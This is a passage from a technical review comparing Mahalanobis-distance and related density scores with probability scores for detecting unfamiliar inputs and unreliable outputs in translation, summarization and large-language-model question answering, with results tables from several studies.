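The background data are a broad sample of text, with general web pages for summarization and web translations for translation. Subtracting the distance from the background centre corrects for texts that would be unusual in any domain. Suppose a BBC article full of rare names has a distance of 900 from the in-domain centre and 950 from the background centre, while a CNN article has distances of 800 and 700. The plain distance ranks the BBC article as more foreign. The relative distances, −50 for the BBC article and 100 for the CNN article, correctly rank the CNN article as more foreign.

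| Out-of-domain input | Plain input distance | Relative input distance |
|---|---|---|
| CNN and Daily Mail articles (summarization) | 0.651 | 0.828 |
| Articles from 38 news publishers (summarization) | 0.799 | 0.930 |
| Reddit comments (translation) | 0.668 | 0.943 |
| Legal texts (translation) | 0.511 | 0.389 |

The gain on Reddit comments is especially interesting because Reddit was the hardest test for the 2023 study's English-to-German model. That study did not try the relative distance. The improvement might not fully carry over, because Ren and colleagues used a different collection of comments and an English-to-French model.

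The method needs background text, but which text is used doesn't seem to matter much. When Ren and colleagues replaced the web translations with single sentences from general web pages, the results were very similar. Both distances failed on legal texts. These texts share more of their individual words with the training data than any other test set does, so they may not be very foreign to the model.

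Ren and colleagues also tested a low-compute approximation of an ensemble, which averages the uncertainty over ten dropout passes. Its AU-ROC on the CNN and Daily Mail articles was 0.497, no better than guessing, while the plain distance on the output embeddings had 0.944. This supports the 2023 finding with a different model, but it doesn't show how an ensemble of separately trained models would have done.

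### What averaging hides

Both teams average the token embeddings of a text before measuring distance, which can erase the difference between in-domain and out-of-domain texts. Hofmann, Huber and colleagues (2026), in *AP-OOD*, illustrate this with two-dimensional embeddings. Each in-domain text has one token near (1, 1) and one near (−1, −1), while each out-of-domain text has one near (−1, 1) and one near (1, −1). Both kinds of text average to roughly (0, 0), so no distance computed from the average can separate them.

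Their method replaces the plain average with weighted averages, using a set of query vectors learned from the in-domain data. For a query w, each token z gets a weight proportional to exp(β z·w), so tokens that point in the same direction as the query count for more, and β controls how much more.

With the query (1, 1) and β = 1, the two in-domain tokens have dot products of 2 and −2 with the query and get weights of 0.98 and 0.02, so their weighted average is 1.93. Both out-of-domain tokens have a dot product of 0, so their average is 0. The detector squares each text's difference from the training data's value, which gives about 3.7 for the out-of-domain text and 0 for the in-domain text, and sums the results over all queries. With β = 0, every token has the same weight, and the method can reproduce the ordinary Mahalanobis distance.

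Hofmann and colleagues tested this on a BBC summarizer and an English-to-French translation model, following the set-up of Ren and colleagues. The table gives the average AU-ROC over four out-of-domain datasets for summarization and eight for translation.

| Score | Summarization | Translation |
|---|---|---|
| Probability score | 0.638 | 0.723 |
| Mahalanobis distance, input | 0.884 | 0.710 |
| AP-OOD, input | 0.989 | 0.748 |

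In summarization, with the threshold set to pass 95% of in-domain inputs, AP-OOD missed 4.7% of the out-of-domain inputs on average, compared with 39.7% for the plain input distance. In translation, even the best version, which uses the decoder's embeddings, missed 70.4%. Some of the translation datasets are news texts close to the training data, which raises the average miss rate.

AP-OOD is slower than the plain distance but still much faster than running the encoder. Hofmann and colleagues describe this version as unsupervised because it trains only on in-domain data. But they chose its settings, including β and the number of queries, by checking which ones best detected a sample of background text, which an operator with no outside text could not do.

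The plain distance did slightly worse than the probability score in translation, which the authors attribute to the task. There is little freedom in how to translate a sentence, so a low probability more likely means that the input is unfamiliar. An article has many acceptable summaries, and a summarization model spreads its probability among them even when the article is familiar. This explanation fits the 2023 results for film reviews and for English-to-Russian, but not for English-to-German, where the probability score did poorly.

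The particular trained model seems to matter as much as the task. Ren and colleagues trained the same type of translation model on the same English-French data and tested it on the same eight datasets. The probability score's average AU-ROC was 0.46 in their tests and 0.72 in the 2023 study. On texts about information technology, it rose from 0.343 to 0.913. The input distance's average hardly changed, from 0.69 to 0.71. The earlier team trained for 2 million steps and the later one for 100,000, which might explain the gap, but neither team investigated it. For someone choosing a detector without out-of-domain examples, this stability is a better reason to use the distance than its average accuracy in translation.

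Results for the distance differed more between the two papers on the output side. For CNN and Daily Mail articles, Ren and colleagues report an AU-ROC of 0.944 for the plain output distance, while Hofmann and colleagues report 0.627. Ren and colleagues fitted the output Gaussian to 10,000 human-written summaries. Hofmann and colleagues used 100,000 training examples and describe the output embeddings as generated by the decoder, which may mean they came from the model's own summaries. These differences in fitting could explain the gap, but neither team tested this. The relative output distance gave much closer results, 0.958 for Ren and colleagues and 0.934 for Hofmann and colleagues.

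## From unfamiliar inputs to wrong answers

Operators usually want to find unfamiliar inputs because the model may handle them badly, but it can also handle an unfamiliar input well or fail on a familiar one. In an example from Vazhentsev and colleagues, the English-to-German model translated the in-domain sentence "So what?" almost word for word as "Was also?", which loses the idiomatic meaning. The encoder distance was only 0.39 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the probability score was 0.99.

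### Output quality on out-of-domain inputs

Shelmanov and colleagues also measured how well their models did on each kind of input. The table shows the two translation models' BLEU scores on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Model | In-domain | Reddit comments | Shuffled sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| English-to-Russian | 31.0 | 24.4 | 6.9 |
| English-to-German | 30.9 | 11.0 | 8.6 |

Shuffling ruined the output of both models. On the Reddit comments, the Russian model's BLEU score fell by about a fifth and the German model's by nearly two thirds. Yet the encoder distance detected these comments about equally well for both models, so detection performance doesn't show how much the inputs harm translation. Vazhentsev and colleagues conclude that the models can't produce adequate outputs for out-of-domain inputs. That seems too strong for the Russian model, which translated Reddit comments only moderately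 worse than news.

In summarization, ROUGE-2, which counts the pairs of adjacent words a summary shares with a reference summary, was between 0.11 and 0.22 on in-domain texts and never above 0.07 on out-of-domain texts. This gap probably exaggerates how much worse the summaries were. A model trained on BBC articles writes a full sentence, while the reference summary of an email is its subject line, so even a good summary would share few word pairs with it.

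The question-answering results show the opposite problem, failure on familiar inputs. A T5 model larger than the one in the detection tests correctly answered 17.0% of RuBQ questions and 11.6% of Mintaka questions. On an equal mixture of the two, it would get 14.3% right. A perfect detector that removed every Mintaka question would raise this to 17.0%, but 83% of the remaining answers would still be wrong.

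### When filtering makes the output worse

Darrin and colleagues tested whether removing the inputs a detector flags improves average translation quality. Their models translated German, Spanish or Dutch into English, and the in-domain data were sentences from the Tatoeba collection. The out-of-domain inputs were either texts from other domains, such as medicine and parliamentary debates, or sentences in other languages, such as Catalan for the Spanish model. They set each detector's threshold so that about 80% of the in-domain sentences passed.

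| | Other domains | Other languages |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU without a detector, in-domain inputs | 46.9 | 60.5 |
| BLEU without a detector, out-of-domain inputs | 43.3 | 18.3 |
| BLEU without a detector, all inputs | 46.2 | 50.1 |
| BLEU after filtering by Mahalanobis distance | 45.4 | 55.3 |
| BLEU after filtering by probability score | 50.9 | 59.7 |

The models translated texts from other domains almost as well as in-domain sentences. Filtering by the distance removed 62.7% of these out-of-domain texts, along with a fifth of the in-domain ones, and average quality fell slightly. The models did badly on inputs in other languages, and removing 60.1% of those inputs raised average quality by about five points.

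The probability score improved the output more in both settings, although it was the weaker detector. Its AU-ROC was 0.73 for other domains and 0.78 for other languages, against 0.78 and 0.92 for the distance. The comparison somewhat favored the probability score, because the researchers trained the translation models further on development data for this score only. Still, the distance had little connection with quality. Its correlation with BLEU was −0.05 among both in-domain and out-of-domain inputs, whereas a useful score would have a strongly negative correlation.

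One of the detectors that Darrin and colleagues propose measures how far the model's token probabilities are from a uniform distribution. Its correlations with BLEU were −0.27 and −0.38. Filtering with it gave a BLEU of 61.6 in the test with other languages, the best result there, but 48.0 in the test with other domains, below the probability score's 50.9.

Shelmanov and colleagues attribute the weakness of the Mahalanobis distance partly to its use of a single Gaussian, which doesn't suit clustered embeddings. Suppose the training data form two equal clusters along one axis, centred at −3 and 3, each with a variance of 1. The overall mean is 0 and the overall variance is 10. A training text at the centre of either cluster has a squared distance of 3²/10 = 0.9, while an input at 0, between the clusters, scores 0 and so looks ordinary. Their two-dimensional plots of the encoder embeddings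 show that such failures can happen but not how often, since out-of-domain inputs may stand out in the hundreds of dimensions that a plot leaves out.

A test on BLOOMZ, a large language model, gave an early hint that the distance might work less well in such models. BLOOMZ's developers had not deliberately trained it on German, so the study used German sentences as the out-of-domain inputs. The distance had an AU-ROC of 0.66, better than the probability score's 0.54 but far below the 0.92 that the distance reached in the specialised translation models.

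### Selective generation

Vazhentsev and colleagues ended their 2023 paper with a plan to use density scores for selective classification, in which a system withholds the predictions most likely to be wrong. The equivalent for text is selective generation, which withholds the outputs with the highest uncertainty scores. In *Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph* (Vashurin, Fadeeva and colleagues, 2024), Shelmanov and his co-authors likewise describe uncertainty scores as a safety component that lets a system abstain. They argue that nobody can build an external checker for every possible task.

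AU-ROC doesn't suit this purpose well, because output quality is often a matter of degree. The group instead uses the prediction rejection ratio. It rejects outputs one by one, starting with the most uncertain, and plots the average quality of those that remain. If A is the area under this curve, then

ratio = (A_score − A_random) / (A_perfect − A_random)

where the perfect score rejects the worst outputs first. Suppose a model gives two right answers and two wrong ones. Random rejection keeps the expected share of right answers at 50%. Perfect rejection raises it to 67%, 100% and 100% after one, two and three rejections, a total gain of 117 percentage points. A score that rejects a wrong answer, then a right one, then the other wrong one produces 67%, 50% and 100%, for a total gain of 67 points. Its ratio is 67/117 = 0.57. A negative ratio means that the score tends to reject the better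 outputs first.

### Density scores in large language models

In 2023, the software library *LM-Polygraph* made the Mahalanobis distance, the relative Mahalanobis distance and robust density estimation available for large language models. The paper introducing it already included a warning that density scores might do poorly at selective generation because they miss ambiguous in-domain inputs.

Vashurin and colleagues then tested the scores on two such models, Mistral 7B and Stable LM 2 12B, with four question-answering datasets, two translation datasets and one dataset of BBC news summaries. The next table groups the outputs by length and gives the prediction rejection ratio. AlignScore measures quality by using a trained model to check whether an output agrees with the reference answer. Sequence probability is the probability score without length normalisation. Sample agreement, which represents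 the best kind of method for long outputs, generates several answers and uses another model to check whether they mean the same thing.

| Output length (characters) | Sequence probability | Decoder distance | Hybrid score | Sample agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 0.71 | 0.12 | 0.63 | 0.64 |
| 3–6 | 0.62 | −0.11 | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| 7–24 | 0.67 | −0.48 | 0.40 | 0.74 |
| 25–85 | 0.57 | −0.14 | 0.02 | 0.71 |
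| 86–138 | 0.54 | −0.23 | −0.03 | 0.77 |
| 139–210 | 0.38 | −0.18 | 0.01 | 0.78 |
| 211–1,000 | 0.26 | −0.14 | 0.10 | 0.63 |

The distance did worse than random rejection at every length except the shortest. The relative distance and robust density estimation were not much better, with ratios between −0.22 and 0.16.

These figures combine results from all the datasets, so a score's result seems to depend partly on how well it separates easy tasks from hard ones. The average AlignScore was above 0.8 for translations and below 0.1 for news summaries, so a score could do well just by rejecting summaries first. Within a single translation dataset, sequence probability had a ratio of only 0.08 to 0.12 on the same quality measure. The distance's ratio of −0.48 may also come from this mixing, since its lowest ratio on any single dataset was −0.14.

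The distance still fails when the datasets are considered separately. In question answering, it averaged 0.02 for Stable LM and 0.04 for Mistral, while sequence probability averaged 0.43 and 0.48. In translation, with COMET, another trained quality measure, the distance stayed between −0.05 and 0.06 and sequence probability between 0.31 and 0.50. The distance succeeded only on GSM8k, a set of school mathematics problems, where it reached 0.29 and 0.38, but sequence probability did better there too, at 0.35 and 0.47.

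### Why the distance fails at this task

The benchmark doesn't isolate the cause of the failure, but several differences from the 2023 tests probably contribute. The most basic is that the benchmark took the reference texts and the test questions from the same dataset in each case. Few inputs were therefore unfamiliar, and the distance mostly ranked familiar ones by how typical they were. The model may easily answer a question on an unusual subject yet lack the fact needed to answer an ordinary-looking one.

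Distance from the reference texts also means something different here. The 2023 translation models had trained on their reference data. A large language model's training data is huge and usually not public, so the researchers used examples from each task instead. A short distance then shows that an output resembles others from the same task, which may themselves be wrong.

The models also lack an encoder, so the distance has to use decoder embeddings, which had worked less well than encoder embeddings in the 2023 study. There may also have been too few reference examples. Vashurin and colleagues set aside 1,000 per dataset for fitting the density scores, but each Mistral embedding has 4,096 numbers. A thousand vectors can vary in at most 999 directions, so their covariance matrix has no ordinary inverse, and the distance depends on how the software handles that.

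### The hybrid score

A hybrid score combines the distance with a probability score. If an output's distance is below a threshold, the hybrid uses only the output's probability rank. Above the threshold, it uses a weighted average of the output's distance and probability ranks. This should use each score where it works best, with the distance for unfamiliar inputs and the probabilities for ambiguous ones.

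In question answering, the hybrid averaged 0.42 for Stable LM and 0.47 for Mistral, almost level with sequence probability. On GSM8k with Stable LM, it had the best ratio, 0.50, and the next best method had 0.45. Vashurin and colleagues therefore treat it as the exception among the density-based methods.

Most of this success seems to come from the probabilities. The distance appears to help only on GSM8k, where the hybrid's ratios are 0.50 and 0.48 for the two models, compared with 0.43 and 0.31 for perplexity, which ranks outputs by their average token log-probability. On the other three question-answering datasets, the hybrid's ratios are within 0.01 of perplexity's.

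### A distance for every token

Vazhentsev, Rvanova and colleagues (2025), in *Token-Level Density-Based Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Eliciting Truthfulness of Large Language Models*, tried to make the distance useful for this task. Their method changes both what it measures and what it compares the result with:

1. The model answers a set of training prompts, and a quality measure grades the answers against references.
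2. The method keeps the token embeddings from good answers only. On five datasets, an answer has to match the reference exactly; on the others, it needs an AlignScore above 0.3.
3. For each layer of the model, the method fits a Gaussian to these embeddings.
4. For a new answer, it computes the Mahalanobis distance of every generated token at every layer and averages over the tokens, which leaves one number per layer. The relative version also subtracts the distance from a background Gaussian.
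5. Principal component analysis reduces the layer distances, which are strongly correlated, to ten numbers c₁ to c₁₀.
6. A linear regression learns to predict poor quality from these numbers and the sequence probability:

U(y) = a + b₁c₁ + … + b₁₀c₁₀ + b₁₁P(y | x)

The method fits the regression on different prompts from those used to fit the Gaussians. Using the same prompts would probably make the distances too small, since a Gaussian lies closest to the points it was fitted to. After fitting the regression, the method refits the Gaussians on all the training prompts.

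The distance worked better on nearly every dataset when measured separately for each token, and the middle layers usually worked better than the last one. Averaging the embeddings first, as the 2023 study did, again gave ratios near or below zero on most datasets. Part of the gain may come from more data, since 2,000 answers of 50 tokens provide 100,000 vectors for each Gaussian instead of 2,000. Using only good answers also added 0.2 to 0.3 to the ratio on the medical dataset MedQUAD and on TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions.

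Vazhentsev and colleagues ranked 14 methods on Llama 3.1 8B in 16 comparisons across 11 datasets. The regression had the best mean rank, 2.94, and sequence probability had 7.81. On Gemma 2 9B, their mean ranks were 3.31 and 8.81. The next table shows some of the prediction rejection ratios for Llama, including those for a version of the regression without sequence probability.

| Dataset | Sequence probability | Regression on distances alone | Regression with sequence probability |
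|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (multiple-choice questions) | 0.405 | 0.504 | 0.816 |
| GSM8k (mathematics) | 0.380 | 0.606 | 0.642 |
| MedQUAD (medical questions, AlignScore) | 0.356 | 0.559 | 0.575 |
| TriviaQA (short factual answers) | 0.687 | 0.394 | 0.702 |
| CoQA (questions about a text) | 0.450 | 0.324 | 0.419 |

The distances clearly help with mathematics and long medical answers. On TriviaQA they barely improve on sequence probability alone, and on CoQA they make the result slightly worse. The large gain on MMLU does not appear with Gemma, where sequence probability alone scored 0.784 and the regression scored 0.769.

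The regression also has an advantage in the comparison with sequence probability because it learns from graded answers. SAPLMA, a small neural network that learns from graded answers too but uses the raw embeddings, is a fairer comparison. Its mean rank for Llama was 5.50, so the distances seem to summarise the embeddings better for this purpose.

Vazhentsev and colleagues also used the method to find false claims in biographies written by Mistral 7B. The distances alone reached an AU-ROC of 0.647, compared with 0.716 for a probability score that ignores alternative wordings with the same meaning. A hybrid of the two reached 0.750.

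### What the repair costs

The method slows generation only slightly. For Llama, the regression added 7.6% to the generation time, and a hybrid of the token distances and sequence probability added 5.3%. Methods that generate five answers and compare them added between 315% and 700%. These figures exclude the time needed to collect prompts with reference answers, run the model on them and grade the results. On most datasets, 200 to 500 graded answers worked almost as well as several thousand. The operator also needs access to the embeddings at every layer, which companies that offer a model only through an online service don't normally provide.

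The group has also worked on scores that avoid these requirements. A 2025 method by Vashurin, Shelmanov and others, which Vazhentsev and colleagues cite, combines an output's probability and its consistency with other sampled answers.

In 2023, Shelmanov and colleagues objected that trained detectors may fail on new kinds of data. The same objection applies to a method that learns from graded answers. To test this, Vazhentsev and colleagues held out one dataset, trained the method on 400 examples from each of the others, and then applied it to the held-out one. They report results for five datasets.

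| Unseen dataset (quality measure) | Sequence probability | Regression with sequence probability | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| SamSum, dialogue summaries (ROUGE-L) | 0.452 | 0.207 | 0.413 |
| SamSum (AlignScore) | 0.218 | 0.314 | 0.229 |
| MedQUAD (ROUGE-L) | 0.297 | 0.304 | 0.293 |
| MedQUAD (AlignScore) | 0.356 | 0.304 | 0.355 |
| TruthfulQA (AlignScore) | 0.277 | 0.122 | 0.283 |
| SciQ, science questions (AlignScore) | 0.582 | 0.598 | 0.644 |
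| MMLU (accuracy) | 0.405 | 0.681 | 0.770 |

The regression scores below sequence probability on three of the five datasets for at least one quality measure, and on TruthfulQA it loses more than half of the ratio. The hybrid does better, probably because it can use the probability ranking when the distances are uninformative. It clearly beats sequence probability on SciQ and MMLU and stays close to it elsewhere. Its largest loss is on SamSum under ROUGE-L. All of these tests used models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, and the researchers list the lack of larger models as a limitation.
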